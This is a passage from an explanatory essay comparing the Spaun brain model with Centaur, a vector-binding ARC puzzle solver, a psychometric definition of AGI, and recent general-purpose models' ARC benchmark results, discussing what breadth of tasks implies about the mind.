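Critics reply that Centaur predicts behaviour without explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall as many as 256 digits in a memory test, while people manage about seven. It would also give reaction times of one millisecond, which no human could achieve. A team at Zhejiang University replaced the instructions of some experiments with an order to always pick a particular option. Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original question, which suggests that it relied on patterns in the data rather than on its instructions.

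These failures involve unusual tests and do not cancel Centaur's success with new participants, but they show that a model can predict choices very well without the limits that shape human choices. Spaun has such limits built in. The items in its memory interfere with one another and fade, so it would lose most of a list of 256 digits, and its arm cannot move in a millisecond. But Spaun makes no predictions about the great majority of the 160 experiments, which involve tasks such as choosing between gambles or learning categories.

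Centaur also illustrates why breadth alone is weak evidence for a theory of the mind. Newell expected that a single system for many tasks would have to reveal the control structure behind human behaviour. Centaur predicts behaviour in many diverse tasks, but its control structure comes from a language model, and nobody has shown that the human mind has the same one.

### The Waterloo group and the ARC puzzles

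To go with his definition, Chollet created a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. A solver sees usually about three pairs of coloured grids, and must infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. No two puzzles have the same solution, so a designer cannot simply program the rule for each one into a solver. The puzzles require only basic ideas about objects, goals, numbers and geometry. Joffe and Eliasmith give average human performance as 85%.

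Their solver uses the same binding operation as Spaun, though it is an ordinary program with no spiking neurons. To represent positions in a grid, it extends the repeated binding that Spaun uses for places in a list. If X is a vector for the horizontal direction and Y for the vertical, the new method binds X to itself x times and Y to itself y times:

position (x, y) = Xˣ ⊛ Yʸ

The exponents can be fractions because the program applies them to the vectors' Fourier transforms. It moves an object three squares to the right by binding the object's position with X³.

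The solver first divides each grid into objects and looks for the simplest set of actions that explains the examples. It then trains small neural networks to determine which objects each action applies to. In one puzzle, the shortest stripe turns red and the tallest turns blue, so the networks have to learn to select stripes by shape rather than position. Finally, the solver applies the rules to the new grid.

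| Puzzles | Explained all the examples | Solved the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, training set | 48.8% | 10.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, evaluation set | 33.5% | 3.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2, training set | 35.9% | 5.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation set | 11.7% | 0% |

The solver does not learn from the training sets, whose puzzles are just easier. The gap between the columns is the table's most informative result. In the first set, the solver could reproduce the examples in nearly half of the puzzles but found a rule that worked on the new grid in only about a tenth, so it often fit the examples without finding the underlying rule.

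On a simpler, one-dimensional version, the solver's success still depended heavily on the operations its designers gave it. There were eleven, such as moving, recolouring and filling an object. The solver got every puzzle right that involved moving an object by one square or filling it in. None of the operations flips an object, and it got 12% right on puzzles that required flipping one. GPT-4, an older, general-purpose language model from 2023, scored 66% on the moving and filling puzzles and 70% on the flipping ones.

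Joffe and Eliasmith acknowledge that their solver is not general intelligence because it relies on a domain-specific language of operations, and that a true solution would have to discover new transformations as it goes. Their work extends vector binding to richer problems than Spaun's digit patterns. It does not answer the objection about designer knowledge, because a larger set of ready-made operations would raise the score without making the solver better at inventing new ones.

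### A definition based on human abilities

Newell had also suggested testing a unified system by having one program take a standard intelligence test. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this idea to define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Gary Marcus, who had praised Spaun's integration, co-wrote the paper.

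They divide intelligence into ten abilities, following a theory that psychologists derived from over a century of mental tests. Each ability counts for 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

GPT-4 scored 27% on this scale and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total score can hide such a gap, because a system could score 90% and still have a form of amnesia. They also describe workarounds that make a system look more general than it is, such as using a very long text input to make up for missing long-term memory.

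Nobody has scored Spaun this way, but it would probably get close to 0%. It knows no history or science, cannot hear and cannot read words. Its arm would add nothing to the score, because the definition leaves out physical skills. Spaun's best chance of scoring is in working memory, where one test requires updating a short list of digits through a series of operations. Spaun 2.0 can add 3 to every number in a list. But working memory also covers words, sounds and films, and Spaun would fail on all three.

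Spaun's eight tasks draw on perception, memory, reasoning and movement, but their subject matter is narrow. Seven are essentially only about digits, and the eighth, reinforcement learning, uses digits to label its choices. Psychologists, by contrast, test each ability with many kinds of material.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises the type that Hendrycks and colleagues propose for its long history of test construction and its precise reference group. But it notes that they do not state whether performance in response to a prompt is enough to meet their definition. This matters for Spaun, which acts only when an experimenter shows it a task code and never chooses what to work on. If general intelligence requires a system to set its own tasks, adding more tasks of the same kind would not bring Spaun closer to it.

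### What today's general-purpose models imply

General-purpose AI models can now do so many more tasks than Spaun that counting them would be pointless. They also do well on tests of learning ability. ARC Prize runs the ARC tests, and its leaderboard, *Results*, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November 2026 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

The third test is a set of small games without instructions, so a player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things out. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 99.9%. In one set of runs, it needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. The number of actions matters for Chollet's definition because each action is a unit of experience with the game. The model has vast prior knowledge, but the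 games are new to it and depend on very little outside knowledge.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human, and it does not say that Astra qualifies. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test. Even so, Astra's results are far better evidence of learning ability than anything Spaun has done.

While it played, Astra also wrote notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact symbolic shorthand that it devised to suit each game. Joffe and Eliasmith's solver could not do this, since it depends on operations that its designers supplied. In 2025, Joffe and Eliasmith had argued that the weaknesses of language models on ARC showed the need for a method that combines neural networks with explicit symbols. A year later, general-purpose models had nearly solved the same puzzles without vector binding. A combined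 method may still use much less computing power, but results on these puzzles no longer support the claim that it is necessary.

A system can perform a wide range of tasks without Spaun's semantic pointers, circular convolution or model of the basal ganglia, so the brain's ability to perform many tasks doesn't show that it must use these mechanisms.

It doesn't follow that the brain lacks them, because two systems can produce the same answers in different ways, as a person and a calculator do when they add. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and AI researchers, says that current AI models are not biologically, cognitively or developmentally plausible. A language model, for instance, learns during a long period of training and then answers questions without changing its weights, whereas living brains learn on time scales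 from seconds to years. Spaun changes its weights only in its reward task, so it is not much better in this respect.

Fellous and colleagues also suggest that a system may need a body to move from "simulated" to "actual" general intelligence. They define an embodied system as one that acts on its surroundings and receives feedback from them. Spaun has an arm, but the experimenter chooses nearly everything it sees, and its drawings affect the next image only in the reward task. Astra's actions in a game constantly change what it sees next, so it fits this definition better than Spaun does, even without an arm.

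One detail of Astra's results bears on the question Spaun's designers set out to answer. ARC Prize tested the same trained model, at the same level of reasoning effort, with two ways of carrying information from one step to the next. Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it had chosen to write, and 98.6% when it could also keep its hidden reasoning and compress long histories. So even in a system with enormous general knowledge, performance depends heavily on what it keeps in memory and how it passes this on to the next step.
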